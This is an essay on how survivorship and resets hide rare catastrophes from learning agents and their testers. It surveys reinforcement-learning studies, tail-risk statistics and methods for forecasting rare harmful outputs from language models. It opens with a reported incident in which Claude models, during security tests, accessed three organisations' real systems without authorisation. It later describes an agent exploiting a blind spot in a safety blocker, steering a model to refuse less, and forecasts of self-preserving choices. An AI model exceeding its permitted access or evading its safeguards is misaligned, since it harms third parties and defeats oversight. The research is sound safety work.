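Resetting an experiment restores only what the experimenter controls. On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). In these tests, a model looks for hidden information in a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left the test systems connected. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic found the cases in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test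 sessions after OpenAI had reported an incident of its own. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Each new session reset the simulated network but did not repair the real systems. The transcripts had contained evidence of the harm for about three months, but nobody had counted it.

### How a successful agent forgets its failures

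Even when a reset meets all these conditions, the bias can come back, because a learner that improves stops producing failures to learn from. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this in deep Q-networks in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). A Q-network is a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network learns from random samples of past steps, which are stored in a replay buffer.

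The buffer usually has a fixed size, so new steps replace the oldest ones. If it holds a million steps and the agent last dies at step 100,000, then by step 1,100,000 it contains only steps the agent survived. A larger buffer delays this, but fatal steps still become rare. If an agent dies 100 times early on and then takes ten million safe steps, fatal steps make up about 1 in 100,000 of its experience. If it draws 32 of those steps at random for each update, it draws a fatal one about once every 3,000 updates.

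A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so learning about safe states also shifts its estimates for fatal ones. Without fatal steps in the data, nothing corrects those estimates. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, where "catastrophic" refers to how much the network forgets. An agent that kept a separate estimate for every state would avoid this problem, since its estimates for fatal states would not change.

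Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker to show the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starting somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Each turn the player moves 0.01 up or down, plus random noise of about the same size, and earns a reward equal to the new height. Going past either end is fatal. The simple solution is to climb when below some threshold and step back when above it. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns about 0.9 a turn and almost never falls, while one who starts in the middle and always climbs falls after about 50 turns with about 37 points.

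The Q-network quickly learned a good policy and stopped dying. With further training, it drifted to a policy of always climbing, because the reward keeps rising right up to the edge. It then died, relearned the good policy and later drifted back to always climbing. In Cart-Pole, where the pole can fall either way and the cart can leave the screen on either side, the network settled at a constant rate of failures, although a perfect policy never fails. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep avoiding them.

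### A learned fear of danger

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network with its own memory. Whenever the agent meets a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The danger buffer stays small enough to keep because catastrophes are rare. The second network trains on equal numbers of states from each buffer and learns to give every state a score F between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the ones that came before a catastrophe. The main network then learns to match

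reward + best estimated value of the next state − λF

where F is the score of the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In Adventure Seeker, with the last five states before each death marked as dangerous and λ at 40, every agent with the fear penalty stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, with five states marked, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failing agents, the score rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so the researchers marked the last 20 states instead.

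They also tested the fear penalty on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three. It clearly reduced deaths in Asteroids but not in Seaquest, where the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points.

Lipton and colleagues also tested an ordinary Q-network that sampled catastrophic states more often than others, and it did no better than one without this change. The gain therefore seems to have come from marking the states that led up to a death, when the agent could still avoid it.

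The score F exaggerates danger, so it can't be read as an estimate of the hazard. If one state in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe, a state that is equally typical of both buffers gets a score of 0.5, although its true chance of leading to a catastrophe is 0.001. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much the penalty can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in dangerous states, the reduction is at most λε. At λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, that is 0.005. At λ = 40, the value for Adventure Seeker, the limit exceeds 1 once ε exceeds 2.5%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

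*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), a later attempt to give agents something like fear, is modeled on how young animals learn about some dangers from others without encountering them. It points out that methods that learn about danger from experience have to visit dangerous states first, which can wreck a robot. It also warns that an agent may come to avoid everything that resembles a remembered danger. This would be a problem for a self-driving car, which has to drive among other vehicles even though they could hit it.

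### The rate of catastrophes in Pong

A year earlier, Saunders and colleagues had tried to train agents without a single catastrophe by having a person watch and block dangerous moves. In Pong, a simple game of table tennis, they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. For about four hours, one of the researchers replaced every move that would have taken it there with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. They then trained another network, the Blocker, to copy the person's decisions and take over the blocking. The agent mastered the game with no catastrophes.

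Other agents received the same penalty, but nobody blocked their moves after the human stopped watching. The penalty was larger than any score they could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. They learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate seemed to settle at a low level above zero.

To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked agent *attempted* a catastrophic move. It did so about once in 100,000 frames, or once in 100 games. These attempts might have been due to chance, because the agent chose its moves at random according to probabilities set by its network. The researchers therefore tested the agent with and without this randomness, and with learning switched on and off.

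| Catastrophic attempts per game of Pong | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random by its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices did not help while it was still learning. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters, and the rate reached zero only when the agent neither learned nor chose at random. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept changing, ranging from one in a billion to three in ten. This fits the forgetting explanation, in which the agent loses its aversion to the move while it plays well, tries it again, takes the penalty and relearns. The zero in the table means only that no attempts were recorded, so a small rate could remain. A frozen agent also cannot adapt if the game changes.

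The Blocker was a fixed safeguard outside the agent's memory, and its reliability depended on the examples it was trained on. In Road Runner, an early version worked until the agent had played 16 million frames. The agent then found a spot at the top right of the screen where it could wait for the coyote to kill it without the Blocker recognising the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 1 in 500 frames to 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 200 for an agent with no oversight.

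Saunders and colleagues also worked out what such examples cost. The time a person must spend watching is

seconds per frame × frames per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, a beginner agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames, so at 0.8 seconds per frame an overseer needed a little over four hours to collect 120 examples. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. An overseer therefore has to wait longer for evidence of what could destroy an agent as the agent becomes safer.

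### Later evidence of forgetting

Both experiments used methods that are now dated, but agents still forget. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three algorithms on four parking tasks, trained in sequence for 500,000 steps each. PPO and Drama lost the ability to park in a perpendicular space after they moved on to diagonal ones. SAC kept that ability as long as its replay buffer held enough steps from the old task, and began to forget as new steps replaced them, as Lipton and colleagues had described. In this study, however, the old experience was lost because the experimenters changed the task, whereas in Adventure Seeker it was lost because the agent succeeded.

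Another recent paper, *TSRL* (2026), cites studies in which reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of correct behaviour. One proposed reason is that the size of each update depends on how much the rewards vary. If so, an agent that succeeds every time would change little, which should slow the drift seen in Pong. *TSRL* still treats forgetting as a practical concern, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls learning a series of tasks one of the major unsolved problems in machine learning. Forgetting an old task is only indirect evidence about repeated catastrophes, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 frames should not be read as a rate for current systems.

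### The hot stove effect

Resets can also lead a learner to overestimate risk. A learner that avoids whatever went badly collects no more evidence about it, so it never discovers that a bad result was a fluke. Denrell and March called this the *hot stove effect* in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose an option gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its true average is zero. A learner tries it once and tries it a second time only if the first result was good.

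| Results | Share of learners | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then stops | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1, −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| +1, +1 | 1/4 | +1 |

The average estimate is −0.25 because a learner whose first result was too good tries again and tends to correct the mistake, while one whose first result was too bad never tries again. The payoffs are not biased, because four learners with these results would make six tries in total, and the payoffs would sum to zero. As with the ruined gamblers, adding up all the results before dividing gives the right answer, but each learner has only its own results.

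A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. It then draws ten more if their average was positive, but only one more if it was negative. Across all such learners, the mean final average is −0.14, and 59% end below zero. A learner that starts with an average of +1 ends on average at 1/6, since ten new draws outweigh the first two. One that starts at −1 ends on average at −2/3. The bias shrinks if the learner keeps sampling.

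A Bayesian learner, which accounts for sample size, has no bias on average over its prior. If such learners sample less after a bad start, most still end up with estimates below the prior average, but a minority end up far enough above it to offset them. This resembles the result for lone survivors, whose estimates were right on average over the prior but wrong for particular hazards.

With resets, the effect also applies to ruin. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of killing the learner each time. Each learner repeats the action until it dies, then resets and never takes it again. A learner that died on the nth try estimates the hazard as 1/n, so the one in a hundred that die on the first try estimate it as 100%. The average estimate across learners is 4.7%, nearly five times the true figure, and 63% of learners estimate too high.

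An agent that forgets its failures will repeat the actions that led to them, which gives it a chance to correct an overestimate of the danger. A permanent danger buffer prevents these repeated deaths but also preserves any mistakes in it. Lipton and colleagues' method marks every state just before a death as dangerous, including states that were safe until the agent made a bad move. A cautious agent could check such states only by going back to them.

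### Datasets of successful runs

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and does not act while it learns. This suits fields such as robotics and medicine, where trial and error is dangerous. Because of that danger, the recordings mostly show things going well. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) note in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that qualified operators usually collect such data, or that somebody steps in before a disaster.

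"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" reports that programs trained on recordings of agents that are reset after failure often do well even with the wrong rewards. In one test, the recordings came from a simulated hopping robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true rewards were replaced with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true values. The programs trained on this data often outperformed the policy that produced the recordings, and they kept the robot upright for longer. The same happened with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

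Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of offline learners. Such a learner can't test an action that is missing from its data, so the algorithm assumes the worst about it. One algorithm in the study subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state. An action recorded 10,000 times therefore gets a hundredth of the penalty of an action recorded once. As a result, the learner tends to stay where it has plenty of data, which they call a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner has only a small chance of leaving the situations that its data cover. If all of those situations are safe, the learner is safe too, whatever the rewards.

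In one example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a key while avoiding lava. In the recordings, runs that touched the lava stop there, while runs that reached the key continue to the end. The algorithm gives missing steps the lowest possible value, so it favors actions that lead to long runs. It found the key with all three kinds of wrong reward. A program that imitated the recorded actions failed because some of them led into the lava.

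The lava runs helped the learner because they remained in the data as short runs. Deleting them would leave only successes, and an action that people often take and usually survive would look safest. Suppose 1,000 drones each attempt a shortcut 100 times, with a 0.1% chance of being lost on each flight, and the dataset keeps only the logs of drones that came back every time. About 905 drones survive, so the dataset records 90,500 successful shortcut flights. Ten other drones each take a safe detour 100 times, adding 1,000 flights. The penalty on the detour is then more than nine times as large as the penalty on the shortcut, and a more pessimistic learner would prefer the shortcut even more strongly.

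The guarantee still holds here because the learner stays within its data. But those data include the shortcut, where one flight in 1,000 ends in a crash. Frequent use makes an action familiar, but familiarity is a good sign of safety only if the data also include the runs that ended badly. Li, Misra and colleagues themselves warn that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what its user wants.

### One life and a mentor

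An agent that cannot be reset after failure and has no recordings to learn from needs another source of information, such as a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that has one in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, which the agent never observes. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through all T rounds.

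The agent can apply the mentor's advice to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies what the mentor did in a different situation, its risk changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, they prove that any agent that asks questions less and less often as T grows will, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe with probability approaching 1. This is true even when the mentor would never cause one, and even if the agent knows L and all the situations in advance.

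In the proof's environment, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. Plaut and colleagues divide this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The safe action varies independently between sections, so learning it for one section doesn't help in another. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the risk of the wrong action is at most 1 in 20,000 per round and averages 1 in 40,000.

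Suppose the agent plays a million rounds, about 100 in each of 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the other 9,000, and about 4,500 guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds only about 0.25% to the total risk, because the agent spends so few rounds in each section, but together they reduce its chance of surviving to about 1 in 77,000. Surviving the first 100 rounds in a section would give it almost no evidence about whether it had guessed right.

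The theorem describes the worst case, and real environments usually have more structure. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern from a known and limited family. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each pattern and lowers it when the mentor departs from that pattern. It asks the mentor at random times and whenever the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. As T grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls toward zero.

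The agent can learn that an action is fatal without trying it, because the mentor's advice provides information missing from the agent's own record. However, the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so if the mentor has a dangerous habit and has been lucky so far, the agent may copy it. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use such an agent.

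The 2024 paper considers only avoiding catastrophe and ignores every other kind of reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work compared the two only in the situations the agent reached. By that measure, an agent that ruins itself in the first round does perfectly from then on, because no action could improve its position.

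They prove that, without any resets, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks questions less and less often. They believe this is the first such proof for an environment with unlimited possible situations. The number of questions in T rounds grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with n = 1 would ask in about 3% of a million rounds. With n = 10, it would ask in 53% of a million rounds and 28% of a trillion.

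Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use because it requires a great deal of computation and a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to build. They suggest recorded experience could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks its mentor. They would also like to study agents that have no mentor and learn caution from harm they survive, as a person might after serious food poisoning. Their model does not cover such agents.

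## Simulated catastrophes and extrapolation from smaller losses

An agent that learns caution from harm it survives is extrapolating from a milder event to a worse one. The other way to estimate the risk of an event that is missing from the record is to simulate it. Both methods replace the missing observations with an assumption. Extrapolation assumes that smaller losses lead up to the fatal one, and simulation assumes that the model of the world produces the fatal event as often as the real world does.

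### Why plain simulation misses rare failures

The simplest way to estimate the chance of failure by simulation is to sample conditions as often as they occur in reality, run the agent and count the failures. If the chance of failure is p, then n runs produce np failures on average, and the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is about 1/√(np). This error comes from the small sample, not from selection. With p = 0.0001, 10,000 runs give one failure on average, so the typical error is as large as p. Cutting the error to 10% takes a million runs, or 100 million if p is one in a million.

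*Importance sampling* needs far fewer runs. The tester simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Let f(x) be the frequency of condition x in the simulator, and g(x) the frequency with which the tester chooses it. If C is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that does not, the estimate from n runs is

(1/n) × the sum over all runs of C × f(x)/g(x)

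Suppose a simulated car meets ice on one trip in 1,000, crashes on one icy trip in ten, and never crashes on a dry road. The true hazard in the simulator is 0.0001 per trip. A tester who puts ice on half the runs gives each icy run a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 have ice and about 500 end in a crash, so the estimated hazard is 500 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0001. The typical error of this estimate is about 4%. Plain simulation would need more than five million runs to be as accurate.

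The proof that the method is unbiased takes one line. Let c(x) be the chance that a run under condition x fails. The average contribution of a run is the sum over all conditions of

g(x) × c(x) × f(x)/g(x) = f(x) × c(x)

and the right-hand side adds up to p. The tester's choice of g cancels out, so it affects only the precision of the estimate, provided that g is above zero wherever a failure is possible. But f does not cancel. It is the frequency in the simulator, so the estimate is unbiased for the simulator's hazard, which may differ from the real one.

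Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when each condition is sampled in proportion to its frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. In practice the tester has to guess that chance, and a bad guess can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that fog is as common and as dangerous as ice, so that the hazard is really 0.0002, but the tester thinks fog is harmless and includes it in only one run in a million. Of 1,000 testers who each do 10,000 runs, about 999 never see a crash in fog and put the hazard near 0.0001. The other sees one crash with a weight of 1,000, which raises the estimate to about 0.1. The average of the 1,000 estimates is correct but, like the average wealth in the coin bet, unrepresentative, because nearly every tester's estimate is half the true value.

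### Searching for failures

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict an agent's chance of failure from its starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough data, so they used runs that earlier, weaker versions of the agent had made during its training. To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

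They tested the method on the simulated body that has to keep standing and on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall.

| Episodes needed | Random testing | Guided testing |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, car (median) | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, standing body (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, car | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, standing body | 510,000 | 15,000 |

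For the standing body, the expected time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor. Guided testing saves less time when estimating a failure rate, because the tester has to sample every kind of failure, not only the easiest one to provoke. It also helped to choose among the 50 versions of the agent, which random testing had mostly failed to separate. The version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable.

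The method depends on the weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that replayed the starting conditions from failures during training. It often beat random testing, but for one agent it found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed on others.

Their test also had a selection effect. They took the starting poses from 100,000 runs of another trained agent and discarded every run that ended in a fall, to make sure that standing was possible from each pose. This precaution was sensible, but the measured rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes therefore applies to poses from runs in which a similar agent had stayed up. Poses that tend to come before a fall would be rarer in the test than in ordinary use.

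### Hazards that the simulator omits

Suppose that a delivery robot has a 0.0001 chance per trip of crashing on ice and a 0.001 chance of being destroyed by a falling load at a building site. Its designers simulate the ice but forget the building site. After a million simulated trips, their 95% confidence interval for the hazard is 0.00008 to 0.00012. After 100 million, it narrows to 0.000098 to 0.000102. The true hazard is 0.0011, eleven times higher than their estimate. Importance sampling would give them the same wrong estimate with fewer simulated trips.

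Three thousand real trips could expose the mistake even though 100 million simulated trips cannot, as long as the record survives the loss of the robot. At a hazard of 0.0011 per trip, the chance that all 3,000 end safely is less than 4%.

A simulator can underestimate a hazard even when its designers leave nothing out. Suppose that one drone flight in 100 meets a violent gust, and that such a gust destroys the drone nine times out of ten. The designers build a simulator with perfect physics but take the frequency of gusts from the logs of drones that came back. Only about one in 991 of those logs contains a violent gust. The simulator therefore gives a hazard of about 0.0009 per flight, while the true figure is 0.009, about 9.9 times higher. The overconfidence factor that Ćirković and colleagues derived for eruptions has the same value when P, the probability of the event, is 0.01 and q,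 the probability of surviving it, is 0.1.

If every violent gust destroyed the drone and its logs, the surviving logs would contain no violent gusts and f would be zero for that condition. Even if a tester added violent gusts, they would have to be given a weight of zero and would contribute nothing to the estimate. The designers need wind data that isn't lost with the drone, such as a weather station's records.

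### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a set of data. One of its main results is that, for a wide range of distributions, losses above a high threshold follow nearly the same family of curves, called the generalized Pareto distribution. If a loss exceeds the threshold u, the chance that it exceeds u by more than y is about

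(1 + ky/s)^(−1/k)

where s is a scale and k a shape. When k is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/s). A statistician estimates s and k from the large losses on record and then reads off the chance of a loss larger than any of them.

The shape, k, strongly affects estimates far beyond the data. With a threshold of 10 million kroner, a scale of 7 million and k = 0, about one in 300 of the losses above the threshold exceeds 50 million, and one in 600 billion exceeds 200 million. With k = 0.5, the proportions are one in 15 and one in 210.

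A standard example is a set of Danish insurance claims for 2,156 fires between 1980 and 1990 that each cost more than a million kroner. Only seven cost more than 50 million. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the data. Resnick, in *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, argued that several other techniques supported McNeil's conclusions.

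*Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) uses these data to price a contract that pays the part of each loss between 50 million and 200 million kroner. The generalized Pareto fit gives a 95% confidence interval for the average payment per fire of −0.03 to 0.23 million kroner. The lower limit is impossible because the contract never pays a negative amount.

Lam and Mottet propose a more cautious method. They assume only that the tail is convex, meaning that the probability curve falls ever more gently beyond some point, as it does in all the common distributions. Among the convex tails that fit the rest of the data, they find the one that gives the largest average payment. This upper limit is 1.99 million kroner per fire, nearly nine times the previous method's figure. The data contain about 196 fires a year, so an insurer covering all of them would have to plan for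 390 million kroner a year under this method, compared with 45 million under the previous one.

To compare the methods, Lam and Mottet drew 100 samples of 200 numbers each from a known distribution and estimated the chance of values in ranges where such samples have little or no data. The 95% intervals from the generalized Pareto method contained the true chance between 37% and 62% of the time. The worst-case bound held at least 94% of the time, but it was too high by a factor of about 5 on average for the nearest range and more than 600 for the farthest.

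Estimating the tail from smaller losses can also help rank options before anyone has seen an extreme loss. In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, Ahn and Kim (2025) prove that if losses have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding a loss shrinks roughly as a power of its size, the option whose tail falls fastest is the safest at extreme enough levels. Suppose the chance of a loss above x is 1/x for one option and 100/x² for another. The second is ten times as likely to cause a loss above 10 but only a tenth as likely to cause one above 1,000. CVaR leads to the same choice once it covers a small enough fraction of the worst cases. This ranking works because the record contains losses of many sizes, whereas the delivery robot's CVaR used a record of identical successes.

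### When ruin has no lesser form

The fire data suit extrapolation for two reasons. A fire that costs 20 million kroner and one that costs 200 million are the same kind of event at different sizes, and the insurer keeps the record, so it loses no data when a building burns down.

Suppose repairs for a delivery robot's scrapes and dents exceed 10 points on one trip in ten, 20 points on one in 100, and 30 points on one in 1,000. Extending the pattern puts the chance of a loss above 90 points, which is enough to destroy the robot, at one in a billion trips. But someone in the crowd destroys the robot on one trip in 100, for reasons unrelated to dents, so the forecast is too low by a factor of ten million. More data on dents would make the fitted curve more precise without reducing this error. Lam and Mottet's bound doesn't help either, because it assumes a convex tail, and a separate cluster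 of fatal losses would form a hump in the tail.

Survivorship can distort the curve even when small losses do lead up to the fatal one. Suppose a robot survives half of its 30-point collisions and a tenth of its 50-point ones. The survivors' records then include a smaller share of the worse collisions, so the fitted curve falls too steeply and underestimates the chance of the fatal collision. The insurer avoids this problem because it still has its records after a building is destroyed.

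### Forecasting what language models will rarely do

Both methods are well suited to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A developer can ask a model the same question thousands of times, starting fresh each time, and even a disastrous answer doesn't stop the test. The difficulty is scale, because a developer may test a model on thousands of questions and then release it to answer billions.

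The simplest forecast multiplies the failure rate in testing by the expected number of questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this with 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, and finds that comparisons between models change with the definition of failure. Like the naive frequency, this method forecasts zero failures for any behaviour that never appeared in testing, however many questions are expected.

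Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can come close to a failure without producing one. For each test question, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero. They convert each probability *a* into a score, −log(−log *a*), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls along a straight line. They fit that line and extend it to the number of questions expected after release.

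On such a line, every tenfold increase in questions divides the exponent of the worst probability by the same number. In this invented example that number is 1.5, and only the first two rows come from testing.

| Questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or 6.5% |

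Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on questions meant to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful text, which takes a single calculation. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

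In a smaller test, they sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each question from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. The method also forecast how often a model would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had led the model to prefer that option.

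Jones and colleagues could check forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because simulating billions of questions would cost too much. They also assumed that questions asked after a model's release come from the same distribution as the test questions, although people who want to misuse the model may adapt to it.

The probability of a fixed text is only a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the latter with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They add a vector to a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The altered model corresponds to g and the original to f. Because f is the actual system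 rather than a simulation, the omitted-hazard problem affects only the choice of questions.

Angell and colleagues first showed why repeated sampling matters by putting 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most probable answer, four of the five answered harmfully at most 1.6% of the time. When those four models gave 10,000 random answers per request, between 18% and 74% of requests produced at least one harmful answer. With importance sampling, 1,000 answers gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The team reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method.

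The main comparison leaves out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't test the smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. The method would be most useful for these rare cases. It also requires access to the model's internal parameters and relies on another program to judge which answers are harmful.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst paraphrase. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the highest probability among the rest, and the forecasts were good. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request would have had versions in both groups,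 which makes the forecast easier than one about new requests.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, find rare answers by sampling only from the original model and regularly shifting effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods that train a sampler to produce realistic examples of a given behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has some examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. That baseline does not help with behaviours too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling.

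Extrapolation has worked less well on real users' prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, using prompts marked as toxic in a collection of real conversations. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute such errors partly to the shape of a model's tail, which may curve away from the straight line, and partly to rare kinds of input that the test lacks. They illustrate the second cause with a simulated grid in which an agent has to reach a goal and 0.15% of the layouts contain traps. A test of 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no traps, while a deployment of 1,920 has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes no traps, the line fitted to it describes only the safe layouts.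 If an agent's results on common layouts reveal little about its results on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare results from common layouts alone.

They therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 in the grid and by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret.

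The training can go wrong because a model can also become predictable by becoming more dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum's main safeguard blocks adjustments that would raise a risk score. When they removed it from the password game and kept the division of inputs fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that chance fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

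However, the training inputs have to include the rare kind. Schwarzer and Niekum added it themselves in the grid and the password game, and they tested the trained models only on kinds of input covered in training.

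## Pooled records from fleets, and the near misses in them

A fleet in ordinary use also encounters dangers that the designers of a simulator or test did not know to include. Some members of the fleet do not survive them, but whoever keeps the fleet's records can count those losses.

Of the thousand agents with a hazard of 0.001, 368 survived 1,000 steps, and their records contain 368,000 steps and no ruin. The other 632 averaged about 418 steps before ruin, so the whole group took about 632,000 steps. Dividing 632 ruins by 632,000 steps gives 0.001, the true hazard.

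The division works for any hazard and any number of steps. An agent takes its kth step only if it survived the k − 1 steps before it, so out of n possible steps the number it can expect to take is

1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p

If a member of a fleet has a chance p of ruin at each step, its chance of ruin within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and dividing that by the expected number of steps it takes gives p. The estimate from any particular group will be slightly off by chance, typically by about 4% when there are 632 deaths.

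The steps that agents took before they died matter as much to a hazard estimate as the deaths themselves. If a company counts the drones it lost but leaves out the distance they flew, it will overestimate the hazard. If it instead includes the full distance it had planned for them, it will underestimate the hazard.

| Calculation | Numbers | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths, all steps taken | 632 / 632,000 | 0.001 |
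| Survivors' records only | 0 / 368,000 | 0 |
| All deaths, survivors' steps | 632 / 368,000 | 0.0017 |
| All deaths, steps planned | 632 / 1,000,000 | 0.0006 |

The result applies to the next agent only if each agent's record outlives it, the agents face similar hazards and fail independently of one another, and they have not changed since the records were made.

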